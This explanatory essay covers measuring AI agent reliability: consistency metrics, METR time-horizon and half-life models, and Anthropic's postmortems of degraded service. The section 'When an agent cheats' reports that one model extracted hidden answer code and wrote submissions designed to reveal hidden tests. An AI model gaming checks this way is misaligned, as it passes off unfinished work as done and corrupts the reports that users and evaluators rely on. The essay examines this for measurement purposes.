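In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate reliability from accuracy. The Princeton University group reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, then chose twelve measures across four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and consume similar resources |
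| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how harmful the violations are |

The outcome consistency score on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time.

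The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. From τ-bench they used 26 airline tasks, leaving out 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. They switched off random word choice where the model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and asked agents to rate their own confidence afterwards.

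Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability over those two years, with reliability improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was only reworded. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it was no better at showing which answers were wrong. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

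These scores do not measure continuity of correct service. An agent that failed every task in exactly the same way each time, and predicted those failures, would score perfectly on consistency and predictability. If a new version succeeded in half its attempts at a task that the old one never solved, its consistency on that task would fall from 1 to 0, although most users would call that an improvement. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, that larger models can solve a task in more ways. They describe their scheme as a working method of measurement, not a new definition, and acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do.

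The scores are more useful alongside accuracy, particularly for deciding how much freedom to give an agent. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to a programmer who reads everything it writes, but could be unacceptable if it issued refunds with nobody checking.

An agent can also fail during a task and still produce the correct final result. For example, it might delete a customer's booking, notice the mistake and create the booking again before the task ends. If the customer tries to check in while the booking is missing, the service has failed, even though the final records are correct. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the whole course of a task and, for agents that act on the outside world, how well they recover.

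### A half-life for agents

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, sets agents software tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This is its 50 per cent time horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute that a human would need for the task. With a 50 per cent horizon of T, the chance of success on a task of length t is

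P(t) = 2^(−t/T)

If the exponential failure law applies to task length, an agent with a half-life of four hours would succeed on half of four-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gives one rationale for this pattern, which is that a task consists of a series of steps and failure at any step can end the attempt.

If the failure rate is constant, as proposed, setting P(t) to 0.8 gives t = 0.32T, so the 80 per cent horizon should always be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, however, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant rate would have put the 80 per cent horizon at 93 minutes and predicted failure on about 6 per cent of 27-minute tasks instead of 20 per cent.

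Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, written in February 2026, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k:

P(t) = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.15, which is closer to the Opus 4.5 ratio of 0.09 but still too high. Matching that ratio requires k to be about 0.48. Ord was puzzled that the estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents, because he had expected it to be closer to the human one. He suspects there is too little data on any single model.

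A falling failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. The analysis compares success on short and long tasks, and does not track when each attempt failed. Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. Suppose that, at every length, the agent has a half-life of 35 hours on 55 per cent of tasks and 33 minutes on the other 45 per cent. The failure rate is constant for each kind of task, yet the combined 50 and 80 per cent horizons are about 4 hours 54 minutes and 27 minutes, almost the same as those of Opus 4.5. The agent fails most of the harder tasks early, so nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easier kind.

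METR's method of calculation could also contribute. METR fits a single smooth curve, 1/(1 + (t/T)ᵇ), to the results for tasks of all lengths and reads both horizons from it. Success on a few very long tasks can flatten the curve, which may lower the 80 per cent horizon even if the agent does no worse on short tasks. The next table extends three curves from the Opus 4.5 figures. The second and third pass through both published horizons.

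| Human time for the task | Constant rate | Falling rate (k = 0.48) | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 0.1% | 12% | 21% |

The falling-rate model and METR's type of curve agree closely in the middle, where there are data, but diverge at the ends. Ord reports a comparison in which the falling-rate model gave a 99 per cent horizon one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's type of curve. METR's curve fits slightly better overall, though Ord finds the falling-rate model more plausible. Much useful work needs 99 per cent reliability, so this disagreement is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict the 99 per cent horizon from the 50 per cent horizon.

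A company also cannot convert these horizons into a mean time to failure. The hours measure how long a person would take, and an agent may finish the same task much sooner. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure continuous runtime. An agent with a five-hour horizon might fail within ten minutes of starting work.

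### When an agent cheats

The horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
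|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

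METR's usual rule is the right one for reliability, because a customer who asks for a working program does not receive correct service when the agent copies the answer to a test, even if the test passes. As a measure of capability, 11.3 hours could be too low, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR adds that the wording of the task and the evaluator's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A company whose instructions differ from METR's may therefore see a different failure rate from the same model.

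### Worse answers from a running service

Evaluators choose their tasks and score the results, but a company that serves millions of people usually doesn't know whether each answer was right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults made Claude's answers worse for several weeks while the service stayed up.

The first fault began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent.

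The second came from a wrong setting introduced on some servers on 25 August. It occasionally caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or to make obvious syntax errors in code. The setting affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for a few days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third is a good example of a dormant fault. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word and choosing among the more likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate routine to find these, and under certain conditions it returned completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide the fault. In late August they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper fault. It affected Haiku 3.5 and may have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4.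 The fault came and went depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The published percentages are shares of requests exposed to a fault, and some of those requests may still have received good answers. Counting users instead of requests gives very different figures. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period of the first fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server, which limited the number of people affected but gave some of them a long run of bad service. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud platform and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

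Anthropic's tests before each release included benchmarks, spot checks and trials on small groups. They missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Small faults are hard to detect. If Claude normally passes 70 per cent of the tasks in an evaluation and every request in the affected 0.8 per cent fails, the score would drop to 69.4 per cent. Engineers would need about 100,000 tasks before the change and as many after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop at the 5 per cent significance level. An evaluation run on correctly configured servers wouldn't detect the first fault. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

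Users noticed the faults first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not initially distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

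Anthropic eventually recorded the episode on its status page as an incident called *Model output quality* (2025), treating bad answers much as other companies treat downtime. Willison (2025) notes a similar earlier entry about faults that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar series of complaints came the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in its products.

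| Change | Period in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it on every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
| Told the model to keep its messages short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

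The model itself had not changed, and developers who used it directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so a test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong. The failure was in the larger system, which included the instructions, stored reasoning and default settings. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

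Only the second change was a malfunction in the ordinary sense. Anthropic made the first deliberately, because in high mode Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In effect, Anthropic accepted more wrong answers in return for fewer late ones. Its tests showed slightly worse answers and much shorter delays on most tasks, which a user with simple questions might welcome. After hearing from customers, Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Users could still choose the higher setting, so whether the service had failed depended partly on whether they knew about that option and what they were trying to do.

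The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only after removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. A drop of that size is far easier to detect than the one in the earlier example. Distinguishing 70 from 67 per cent takes about 3,800 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

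The bug that cleared Claude's reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most sessions where engineers might have noticed it. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as its customers, and to gradually introduce any changes that might reduce quality.
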